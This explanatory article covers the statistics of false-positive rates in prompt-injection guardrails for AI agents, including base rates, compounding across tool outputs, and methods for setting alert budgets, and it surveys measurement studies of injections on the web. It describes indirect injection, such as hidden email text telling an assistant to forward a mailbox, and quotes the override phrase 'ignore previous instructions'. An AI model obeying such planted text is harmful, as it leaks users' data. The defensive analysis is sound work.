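# False-positive budgets for AI guardrails, and why alert fatigue gets them switched off

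## What is a false positive in an AI guardrail, and why are most alerts false when attacks are rare?

Companies now connect large language models, which take in and produce text, to tools that let them read a mailbox, open web pages, query a database and run code on a user's behalf. Engineers call such a model an agent. The agent reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool as a single stream of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) identifies this as the weakness, because applications mix instructions with other people's data and nothing reliably marks where the instructions stop and the data begin.

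Prompt injection is text that uses this gap to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or have it reach the agent inside something it fetches, such as a web page, email, file or tool output (indirect injection). For example, an employee might ask for a summary of a supplier's email that contains white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The employee never sees that text. Gavish (2026) adds in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an indirect injection may not need any input from the user.

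A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects its inputs, outputs or actions. Its detector, either a small trained classifier or a second language model acting as a judge, scores each item by how much it looks like an attack. Someone chooses a threshold, and the guardrail flags every item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

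### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day, each with 20 tool outputs, so the guardrail screens 1,000,000 outputs a day. Of these, 100 contain an injection. At the threshold the company has chosen, the detector catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. Every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
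|---|---|---|
| Injected (100) | true positive: 80 | false negative: 20 |
| Harmless (999,900) | false positive: 9,999 | true negative: 989,901 |

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags. Three ratios summarise the table, and people mix them up constantly.

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all harmless items}} = \frac{9{,}999}{999{,}900} = 1\%$$

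$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all attacks}} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all flagged items}} = \frac{80}{10{,}079} \approx 0.8\%$$

The false-positive rate (FPR) and recall together make up the detector's operating point, and both change with the threshold. A vendor can measure them in a laboratory using a set of harmless texts and a set of attacks, in any proportion. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all screened items that are attacks, which is a property of the traffic rather than the detector. The same product at the same threshold can therefore have a precision of 90% in one company and under 1% in another.

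The person reading alerts notices the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. For the analyst at the example company, about 99 of every 100 alerts are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless text.

Accuracy, the share of items that a detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the example detector's 99.0%.

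### What a wrong flag costs, and whom

The harm from a false positive depends on what the guardrail does after a flag. There are five common responses, and a single deployment may use several of them for different scores or tools.

- The guardrail logs the item and lets it through. If it does this with everything, it runs in monitor-only mode. A wrong flag costs the user nothing. The analyst who reads the log pays for it, if anyone reads the log.
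- It shows a warning and carries on. The user loses a few seconds, and perhaps some willingness to read the next warning.
- It drops the suspect text and lets the agent continue with the rest. The user gets an answer with a hole in it, often without knowing. The author of the dropped text can lose too, such as a supplier whose quotation never reached the comparison.
- It stops the task. The user loses the result and the operator has already paid for the computation. Work that stops halfway can be worse than work that never started, for instance when the agent has cancelled the old booking and not yet made the new one.
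- It holds the item and asks a person. The cost is that person's attention, plus the delay while the agent waits.

A missed attack usually harms the organisation whose data leaks, or its customers, rather than the people who deal with false alarms. So the people who want a low threshold are often not the ones it inconveniences.

A guardrail with low precision can still be useful in some of these settings. If it drops flagged text automatically, the example company blocks 80 of its 100 injections and loses 9,999 harmless outputs out of a million, which some companies would accept. Low precision is a much bigger problem when a person has to open all 10,079 alerts to find the 80 injections, because people who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop checking them.

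### Why the base rate dominates

Bayes' theorem gives the general result. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the FPR. Attacks that the detector flags make up a share $\pi r$ of all items, and harmless items that it flags make up a share $(1-\pi)f$. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.0001$, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$ this comes to 0.8%, as in the table. Rewriting the formula in odds makes it easier to see what is going on:

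$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Before the detector checks an output, the odds that it contains an injection are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by $r/f$, which here is 0.8 divided by 0.01, or 80. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds to only 80 to 9,999, so a flagged output is still very unlikely to contain an injection.

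The odds form also shows which improvements are worth having. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only from 80 to 100, and precision from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the FPR tenfold, to 0.1%, raises precision to 7.4% with recall unchanged. Solving for the FPR that a target precision $P$ requires gives

$$f = r \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

For half of all alerts to be real, the example company needs an FPR near 0.008%, which produces 80 false alerts a day alongside the 80 true ones. For nine in ten to be real, it needs an FPR of about 0.0009%, or nine false alerts per million outputs. As a rule of thumb, when attacks are rare, precision is about one half when the FPR equals recall times the base rate.

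An output that the detector passes is very probably harmless. Only 20 of the 989,921 outputs it passes contain an injection, or about one in 49,500. The rate before screening was one in 10,000, so the detector reduces an already small risk by a factor of about five.

### Axelsson's argument for intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

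He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site suffers at most two attempted intrusions a day, and each one shows up in about ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

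With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are. If ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day, compared with the two intrusions. At 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson wrote that at that point nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detection system can do. He doubted that even systems built on fixed rules could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

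Axelsson's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but his inputs are less certain, and he conceded that his probabilities were subjective and should be replaced with measurements. The least certain input is the share of false alarms a person can tolerate. In the August 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he assumed that an officer could cope with about half of the alarms being false, and acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. He thought the assumption was generous, because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most of them would have stopped trusting the device well before that point.

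He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more audit data while intrusions do not increase as quickly. Agents largely fit that expectation, since each extra tool call adds one more item to screen and nearly all of those items are harmless.

### How common are injections in real traffic?

Everything above depends on the assumed rate of 100 injections in a million. Measurements now exist, but each covers something slightly different from what a deployer wants to know.

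The best count for the open web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled websites, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Running a machine-learning detector over all of it would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, most of them variations on "ignore previous instructions". They then sorted the 27,860 matches by hand and by rule, separating text that worked as an instruction to a machine from text that merely described or quoted one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million, which is a twelfth of the rate at the example company.

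Their search illustrates the base-rate problem. It matched 20,350 of 1.2 billion pages, but 10,674 of those matches held no injection. They were pages such as tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. The FPR was only about 0.0009% of all pages searched, yet more than half of the matches were false positives because real injections were so rare.

Eight per million probably undercounts injections, because a phrase list misses any attack in unusual wording, but it may overstate the danger to agents. Of the 12,075 injections, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, a part of the server's reply that browsers never display and many agents never read. Site operators had written 80.6% of them for their own pages. Strangers planting instructions in comments or forum posts, the case people usually worry about, accounted for 220 injections on 127 pages, or roughly one page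 in nine million. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which adds finds from two internet-scanning services, only 13 tried to extract secrets, while 8,894 tried to disrupt or corrupt the model's output and 4,093 tried to keep machines from reusing the content.

Google described a comparable scan in April 2026. The company searched Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the matches, and had people check the results. It reported that simple searches turned up mostly harmless text, much of it in research papers and security articles. It published no absolute rate, but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so any fixed figure will become outdated. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins, which leaves out most social media, and it contains no email or company documents.

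Evidence from the pages that agents actually open would be better, because agents don't read a random sample of the web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched keyword patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates. Three frontier models voted twice each on every candidate, and 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got the four votes out of six needed to count as an injection.

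That 5.3% approximates the precision of a lightweight first-stage screen on live traffic. If the models voted correctly, about 19 in 20 of the pages it flagged were false positives. The figure is not a base rate, because the denominator includes only pages that already looked suspicious, and the total number of pages the agent read is not public. The count works out to around 150 distinct injected pages a day for one product, so real agents do encounter injections regularly.

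The high end of the range comes from a security vendor. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) puts detections of longer malicious payloads at close to 1% of observed prompts in May 2026, after a roughly fivefold rise since March. A detection rate counts false alarms as well as attacks. The example company's guardrail flags 1.008% of all outputs when the true rate of injection is 0.01%, so a report based on its alerts alone would overstate the injection rate about a hundredfold. A steady FPR cannot explain a fivefold rise in two months, so the attacks, the harmless traffic or the detector must have changed. The rise does not show how much of the 1% consists of real attacks.

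The plausible range therefore runs from about 8 to at most 10,000 per million, a factor of more than a thousand, and precision depends on where in that range the rate falls. The table assumes 80% recall throughout.

| Injections per million items | Precision at 1% FPR | at 0.1% FPR | at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (a random crawled page) | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 100 (the example company) | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
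| 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 10,000 (the vendor's detection rate, taken at face value) | 45% | 89% | 99% |

At an FPR of 1%, most alerts are false in every row of the table. At lower FPRs, whether most alerts are false depends on the injection rate, which most organisations don't know and can't easily measure. If the true rate is 100 per million, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains one injection on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The rate can also change quickly, and a company that someone decides to attack can move down several rows within a day.

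Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as an injection. Khodayari and colleagues count any text that works as an instruction to an automated reader, including a site owner's "do not train on this content". Chen and colleagues require an attempt to redirect the agent away from its task. Google treats a note that asks AI summarisers to add useful context as benign. Flagging such a note is therefore a true positive under Khodayari and colleagues' definition and a false positive under Google's. An FPR is hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the benign examples and what rule they used.

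### How small rates compound

An FPR always refers to some unit, and the unit that a detector scores is rarely the unit that a user cares about. The example detector judges single tool outputs. A user cares about the whole task, and a task has 20 outputs, any one of which can set off a false alarm. If each harmless output has a chance $p$ of a false flag, and the flags are independent, then all $n$ outputs pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false flag is

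$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 20$, the chance of at least one false flag in a task is 18.2%. At the example company, a guardrail that stops the task at the first flag would interrupt about 9,100 harmless tasks a day to stop about 80 attacks. The chance of a false interruption rises with the number of outputs the agent reads, and reaches 63% at 100 outputs.

Turned around, the formula converts a limit on tasks into a limit on items. If the company accepts a false interruption in a share $\alpha$ of harmless tasks, each output may have an FPR of at most

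$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $n = 20$, that is 0.05%. Even at that rate, the guardrail raises about 500 false alerts a day. Precision would be 14% if recall stayed at 80%, but recall generally falls when the threshold goes up.

The same thing happens within a single document when a detector scores it in pieces. Some detectors do this because a short malicious sentence is easy to miss in a long text. They cut the text into overlapping windows, score each window and use the highest score for the whole document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, DeFuse, built to catch injections that lie dormant until the user says something innocuous such as "thanks". It scores windows of 15 words and moves forward five words at a time. A 2,000-word document with an attack inserted has 402 windows. At an FPR of 1% per window,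 the formula gives a harmless document with that many windows a 98% chance of being falsely flagged. Keeping the FPR for such documents at 1% would require a per-window FPR of about 0.0025%.

In their tests, with the threshold fixed at a score of 0.5, DeFuse wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts, 30.6% at 100 words, 85.6% at 500 words and all of them at 2,000 words. The fixed threshold caused this increase, because the detector remained almost as good at telling attacks from harmless text. Its AUC, the probability that a random attack outscores a random harmless document, fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9978. The formula fits these results surprisingly well, given that neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so cannot be independent. With a constant false-positive rate of 2% per window, it predicts that 30% of harmless texts will be flagged at 100 words, 86% at 500 words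 and 98% at 1,000 words, where the measured figure was 98.4%.

Length probably doesn't fully explain the differences in FPR. Szczepaniak and colleagues also set a threshold to give a 5% FPR on emails from the Enron corpus, then applied it unchanged to other collections at their natural lengths. The FPR on long government reports, with a median of 1,335 windows, was 83.9%. They attribute the failure to the number of windows rather than the kind of text, which seems right for the government reports. But the same threshold flagged 17.7% of harmless pages from C4, a collection of ordinary web text, against 5.8% of the Enron emails, although the typical C4 page is barely longer than the typical email. Either C4 has a tail of very long pages or the type of text also matters.

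False alarms from guardrails in a row compound in the same way. Suppose the company checks the user's prompt, all 20 tool outputs and 20 actions that the agent proposes, each at an FPR of 1%, and any flag stops the task. Those 41 checks would stop 34% of harmless tasks. When the rates differ, the share stopped is one minus the product of all the $(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the FPR of check $i$. Stacking checks is still useful because a second check can catch attacks that the first one missed. When Chen and colleagues counted an attack as caught if a small open model flagged any of three text versions of the same page, recall rose from 74% for the best single version to 88%. But under that rule, a false alarm on any one version also flags the page.

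Independence means that a false flag on one output doesn't change the chance of one on the next, and that every output carries the same risk. Neither is true of real traffic. An agent may open the same harmless page five times in one task and trigger five false alarms. A security team whose agents read articles about prompt injection all day will see far more flags than the payroll department. Such clustering lowers the share of tasks that the guardrail interrupts, but concentrates the interruptions in certain tasks and teams. The example company's 9,999 false alerts could affect 20% of all tasks if each fell in a different task, or 1% if they came in full sets of 20. Assuming independence gives 18%, near the top of that range. The company can find its actual share only by counting interrupted tasks in its own traffic.

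The chance that at least one of $n$ checks fires never exceeds the sum of their individual chances, even if the checks are dependent. Dividing the task-level limit by the number of checks therefore always keeps the average within the limit. For the example company, this gives 1% divided by 20, or 0.0500% per output, slightly below the 0.0502% that the exact formula allows if the checks are independent. However, the company-wide average can be 1% even if false positives are so concentrated in the security team that it cannot get any work done.

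## How is an acceptable false-positive rate chosen?

The 1% limit on interrupted tasks in the last calculation was an assumption. A real company needs a way to set its false-positive budget, the most false alarms it will accept. It can work backwards from the number of alerts its staff can review, or from the share of tasks it is willing to interrupt. It can put a price on false alarms and missed attacks, then find the threshold with the lowest total cost. Or it can fix a rate and choose the detector that catches the most attacks within it. For the example company, these methods give budgets from about 0.003% to 1%.

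### Review capacity

Suppose the company has three analysts who can each spend three hours a day on guardrail alerts, and each alert takes five minutes. Together they can handle 108 alerts a day. True alerts use up part of that capacity, and false ones can fill only what is left. If $K$ is the capacity and $N$ the number of outputs screened, the FPR can be at most

$$f = \frac{K - N\pi r}{N(1-\pi)} = \frac{108-80}{999{,}900} \approx 0.003\%$$

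That leaves room for 28 false alerts a day, compared with 9,999 at the current setting.

If a guardrail raises more than the $K$ alerts that analysts can review, some go unread, and if it raises far fewer, the company pays for idle analysts. Provost and Fawcett call this problem workforce utilisation in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They treat $K$ as fixed because a company usually can't expand its workforce at short notice.

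The formula depends on the number of true alerts, which the company doesn't know. It also holds recall at 80%, although a threshold strict enough for 28 false alerts would catch fewer attacks. If recall fell to 50%, the 50 true alerts would leave time for 58 false ones, and the limit would double to 0.006%. The time per alert affects the limit much more than either of these.

Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, built a detector around a budget for how many alerts analysts would review. It looks for targeted email that lures an employee to a fake login page. The security team at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set the budget at ten alerts a day, which it considered very tolerable because its analysts already processed a few hundred alerts daily. The detector was tested on nearly four years of the laboratory's email,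 about 370 million messages.

The daily alert budget determines which clicks raise an alert, so nobody had to pick a score threshold. The detector ranks each click on an emailed link by how rarely staff visit the site and how unusual the sender is. It raises an alert if the click would have been among the N most suspicious of the past month, where N is 30 times the daily budget. The researchers budgeted four alerts a day for each of two kinds of impersonation and two for emails from hijacked staff accounts, which they expected to be rarer. The detector raised ten alerts or fewer on 80 of 100 randomly chosen days.

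The detector caught 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, with an average false-positive rate of 0.004%. A rate of 1%, the lowest that earlier detectors had achieved, would have produced more than 2,500 alerts a day.

The 0.004% is a share of all email, but the detector scores only messages whose links someone clicked. There were about 1,400 of those a day, so ten alerts a day are roughly 0.7% of the messages it scored. That is much closer to the 1% the researchers rejected as impractical, although the workload is the same either way. A company that borrows someone else's rate needs to check what it is a percentage of.

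Analysts dismissed over 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject line, sender and link. They spent about 30 seconds on each of the rest, most of which were also false. Less than 1% of the alerts were therefore real spearphishing. That precision is about as low as the example company's and far below the one in two that Axelsson assumed an officer would need. The team could still tolerate it because a month's alerts took one analyst under 15 minutes.

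At that average of about 2.6 seconds per alert, the example company's nine analyst-hours would cover some 12,500 alerts a day, and its budget would rise from 0.003% to about 1.2%. Its analysts probably couldn't work that fast, because judging whether a paragraph in a tool output is an injection takes longer than dismissing an advert by its subject line, and nobody in the Berkeley study had to keep up the pace for hours. Still, a better alert screen can help as much as a much better detector.

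An attacker could also exploit a capped budget. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that several successful campaigns on one day could hide each other, because clicks from the earlier ones make it harder for the later ones to trigger an alert. They suggest raising the budget on days with many attack alerts.

### Interrupted tasks

A company whose guardrail stops the agent may care more about interrupting users than about overloading analysts. If it limits false stops to 1% of harmless 20-output tasks, the compounding formula gives an FPR of about 0.05% per output. That would produce about 500 false alerts a day, 18 times as many as the analysts have time to review.

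The company can count outputs per task from its own logs, but it has to decide what share of tasks it is willing to interrupt. It can sensibly compare that share with how often the agent already fails. If the agent fails 10% of its tasks, users may barely notice one more failure in a hundred, but if it fails only 1%, the same budget doubles the failure rate.

A guardrail can stay within its budget on average and still interrupt some users far more than others. Suppose half of the tasks have five outputs and the other half have 35, so the mean is still 20. At 0.05% per output, the guardrail interrupts 0.25% of the short tasks and 1.7% of the long ones. The company stays within its 1% budget, but people who give the agent long tasks see about seven times as many interruptions per task as everyone else. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies alarms based on an agent's internal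 activations, describes two remedies: hold the worst-affected group to the limit, or give each group its own limit. Its experiments used neither, because several groups of test tasks had too few examples to set separate limits.

The budget should also apply to the decision users experience, however many detectors feed into it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, calls the budget "a property of the decision". Its seven detectors, each set to a 10% FPR, together sent 47% of cases to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the overlap between them reduced reviews only slightly. The benchmark therefore sets one threshold on the combined score.

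The method's biggest defect is that it ignores missed attacks. A detector that never flags anything meets every limit on interrupted tasks.

### Expected cost

Weighing both kinds of mistake requires a price for each. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed attack and $p$ the probability that a particular item is an attack. Flagging the item costs $(1-p)C_{FP}$ on average, and passing it costs $pC_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

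$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/101. The company should then flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack, even though about 99 in 100 items near that threshold are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a bank that refuses a large card payment it believes is probably legitimate. The refusal can be rational because approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank much more than refusing a legitimate one.

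A detector's score usually isn't the probability in this formula. If a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, its scores suit traffic that is half attacks. Elkan derives the correction for a different base rate. To apply it, the company multiplies the odds implied by the score by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 99 to 9,999 at the example company, or a probability of just under 1%. The cut-off that minimizes its expected cost is therefore a score of about 0.99. A cut-off of 0.5, a common default, would be right only if a miss cost about 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. These calculations assume that the scores were accurate probabilities on the training mix, which is often untrue.

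The same costs can be applied to the detector's whole range of settings. The average cost per screened item is

$$\pi(1-r)\,C_{FN} + (1-\pi)f\,C_{FP}$$

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the FPR by $df$ and recall by $dr$. It saves $\pi C_{FN}\,dr$ in missed attacks and adds $(1-\pi)C_{FP}\,df$ in false alarms. The cheapest threshold is the one where these are equal, which gives

$$\frac{dr}{df} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}}{\pi\,C_{FN}} = \frac{0.9999}{0.0001 \times 100} \approx 100$$

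The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR. A slope of 100 means that one extra percentage point of recall justifies an increase of at most 0.01 points in FPR. At the example company, that is one more attack caught for every 100 extra false alarms, which matches the price ratio.

The company needs its detector's ROC curve to find the FPR that matches the slope. The recall figures below are invented for illustration, except for the 80% at a 1% FPR used earlier in the example. Costs are multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

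| FPR | Recall | False alarms a day | Missed attacks a day | Daily cost if a miss costs 10 | if it costs 100 | if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail off | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.003% | 40% | 30 | 60 | 630 | 6,030 | 60,030 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 100 | 50 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| 0.05% | 64% | 500 | 36 | 860 | 4,100 | 36,500 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,300 | **4,000** | 31,000 |
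| 1% | 80% | 10,000 | 20 | 10,200 | 12,000 | **30,000** |

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest setting is a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, the guardrail costs more than having none, and this doesn't depend on the invented figures. The 80 attacks it catches are worth 8,000 false alarms, but it produces nearly 10,000. The company's current setting breaks even only if a miss costs at least 125 times as much as a false alarm, so someone who wants to switch the guardrail off may have calculated that it costs more than it saves.

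This method's weakness is that the costs are hard to estimate. Raising the ratio of a missed attack's cost to a false alarm's cost from 10 to 1,000 moves the best FPR from 0.01% to 1%, and few companies could say where in that range they are. A false alarm might take five minutes of an analyst's time or lose a customer. A successful injection might produce a silly summary or leak the whole mailbox. Even *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which gives both a cost-based objective and one with a fixed budget, did not measure any application's costs.

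Provost and Fawcett suggest working with ranges. In one of their examples, harmless cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, a false alarm costs \$10 to \$20 and a miss costs \$200 to \$250, so the slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. If the same classifier is best throughout that range, the uncertainty barely matters. Prompt injection is much harder because estimates of how common injections are run from 8 to 10,000 per million. Even if a miss costs exactly 100 times as much as a false alarm, the slope could be anywhere from about 1,250 to about 1.

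It is also easy to assign the wrong loss to an outcome. Elkan criticises a widely used set of loan data whose cost table lists zero for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and one unit for refusing a good customer. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. The same mistake with a guardrail is to count a stopped task as a loss only when the alarm was false, even though the user loses the work either way. Correcting this hardly matters when a miss is 100 times as bad as a stopped task, because the cut-off moves from 1/101 to 1/100. It matters more when a miss is only twice as bad, because the cut-off moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

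### A fixed rate and the most recall

The Neyman-Pearson criterion, named after two statisticians, avoids prices altogether. It fixes the highest acceptable FPR and asks for the threshold $t$ with the most recall:

$$\max_t\; r(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(t) \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is a limit on the FPR itself. To compare products, a buyer plots each detector's ROC curve, draws a vertical line at $\alpha$ and picks the detector whose curve crosses it highest. Provost and Fawcett give an example of three classifiers and three limits in which a different classifier is best at each limit, so a company can't reliably pick the best detector before it sets a false-positive budget.

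Ho and colleagues made this sort of comparison with their budget of ten alerts a day. Their method caught 17 of the 19 campaigns, while three standard anomaly-detection methods, given the same budget and the same information about each email, each caught three or four. To catch 17, the best of the three would have needed 91 alerts a day and the worst 2,455.

The criterion is convenient for research because it needs neither the base rate nor any costs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses it to judge how well detectors allow or block prompts within a limit on false positives. The paper sets a limit because false positives interrupt work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add operating costs. These are good reasons to keep the rate low, but they don't determine what the limit should be. On the invented curve, the example company gets 80% recall with a 1% limit and 64%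 with a 0.05% limit, and the criterion gives it no reason to prefer either.

Capping missed attacks instead of false positives leaves the same gap. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that a judging model misses, then searches for the instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible. This suits a company with a firm security requirement. If the example company had to catch 80% of injections, it would get 9,999 false alarms a day and would have to find people to read them or let the guardrail act without human review.

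Statistical methods can help a deployment keep to a chosen false-positive rate, but they don't help it choose one. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration step to an existing classifier to control how often legitimate inputs trigger an intervention. In a phishing test where 2% of emails were attacks, it removed 25 false reviews per 10,000 emails. At a million tool outputs a day, a similar reduction would remove about 2,500 reviews daily, enough to keep the example company's analysts busy for more than three weeks. The guarantee covers the false-positive rate, and Bista and colleagues leave the effect on workload to be measured.

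Most guardrail papers that report a fixed rate use 1%, and some also use 0.1%. These rates are conventions, not calculations based on the number of analysts, a limit on interrupted tasks or estimated costs. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), reports results at 5% for comparison with earlier papers and at 1% as a stricter setting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates injection detectors, uses 1% and cites earlier work on injection and on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model's training data included a given record. It argues that low rates matter because a deployed detector processes far more harmless outputs than attacks. This is a good reason to choose a low rate, but it doesn't favor 1% over 0.01%.

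The convention probably persists partly because test sets are small. One set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 339 harmless tool outputs, so 1% is about three. A researcher would need more than 30,000 harmless outputs to expect one false alarm at 0.003%. Reporting at 1% is fine for comparing detectors, but it is a poor default for a deployment. The example company could justify 1% only if a miss cost around 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, or if analysts could clear an alert in about three seconds.

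### Why the methods disagree

Each method counts something different and ignores the rest, so the answers also respond differently when conditions change.

| Method | What the company fixes | FPR for the example company | If traffic doubles | If attacks become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | alerts per day | 0.003% | falls | falls |
| Interrupted tasks | share of tasks stopped | 0.05% | stays the same | stays the same |
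| Expected cost | price of a miss relative to a false alarm | 0.1% at a ratio of 100 | stays the same | rises |
| Neyman-Pearson | the FPR itself | whatever the company enters, often 1% | stays the same | stays the same |

The two methods conflict most seriously in the last column. Suppose the number of injections rises from 100 to 130 a day. At 80% recall, true alerts now make up 104 of the 108 alerts that staff can review, so the capacity method cuts the company's false alerts from 28 to four and makes the threshold much stricter. Under the cost method, the slope falls from 100 to about 77, and the company should accept more false alarms because each flag is now more likely to be real. The company should want the larger budget that the cost method gives, but its current staff can only handle the smaller one. Ho and colleagues follow the cost argument when they suggest a bigger budget on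 days with many attacks, which means staff have to work longer on those days.

Traffic growth causes a similar problem. If outputs and injections both double, the 160 true alerts alone exceed the analysts' capacity, and no FPR is low enough. The other methods don't reflect this change.

Part of the gap between 0.003% and 0.1% comes from treating the number of staff as fixed. Suppose the only harm from a false alarm is the five minutes spent reading it, and a miss is 100 times as bad. The 0.1% setting produces 1,070 alerts a day, which take 89 hours to read, ten times the reading time the company has. On the invented curve, hiring people to read them would still be worthwhile, because the 0.1% setting catches 30 more attacks than the 0.003% setting, equivalent to saving 250 hours, for about 83 extra hours of work.

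People in different jobs tend to favour different methods. The head of the security team has to explain the backlog, so a limit on alerts makes sense to her. A product manager hears from users whose tasks stopped and will probably prefer a limit on interruptions. A risk officer who has to compare the guardrail with other uses of the money needs costs, however rough. A buyer comparing vendors wants one fixed rate, because he can ask every vendor for it even if they know nothing about his traffic. If these people argue only about the percentage, they may not notice that they are protecting different things.

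### Limits stated as shares of alerts

Static-analysis tools, which read program code without running it and warn about likely bugs, offer some of the clearest published limits. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, described Google's platform for such tools in 2015. Before the platform accepts a new tool, its author must show that developers would see a real problem in at least 90% of its warnings. After that, developers can click a "not useful" link on each warning, and Google tracks

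$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{\text{not useful}}{\text{not useful} + \text{please fix} + \text{apply fix}}$$

Google puts a tool on probation if its false-positive rate is 10% or more, and the tool's author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may turn the tool off immediately, though in practice the team usually works with the author to fix it. Coverity, which sells a bug finder, aimed for fewer than 20% false reports from its established checks and found that more than 30% easily caused problems.

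These percentages are shares of alerts, so they limit precision. They say nothing directly about the share of harmless items that a tool flags. If the example company read Google's 10% as an FPR, it would accept 100,000 false alarms a day, and 99.9% of its alerts would be false even if it caught every attack. Applied correctly, with recall held at 80%, the limits are extremely strict:

| Limit on false alerts as a share of all alerts | False alerts a day | FPR |
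|---|---|---|
| 10% (Google, probation) | 9 | 0.0009% |
| 20% (Coverity, target) | 20 | 0.002% |
| 25% (Google, possible switch-off) | 27 | 0.0027% |
| 30% (Coverity, problems likely) | 34 | 0.0034% |

Even the 28 false alerts that the analysts could handle would be 26% of the total, enough for Google to consider turning the tool off. Code analysis can meet such limits because the faults it looks for are common. One group of style checks at Google produced about 79,000 results a day. Staying under Google's limit is far harder when only one output in 10,000 contains an injection, so an injection detector that exceeds it isn't necessarily worse than a code-analysis tool that meets it.

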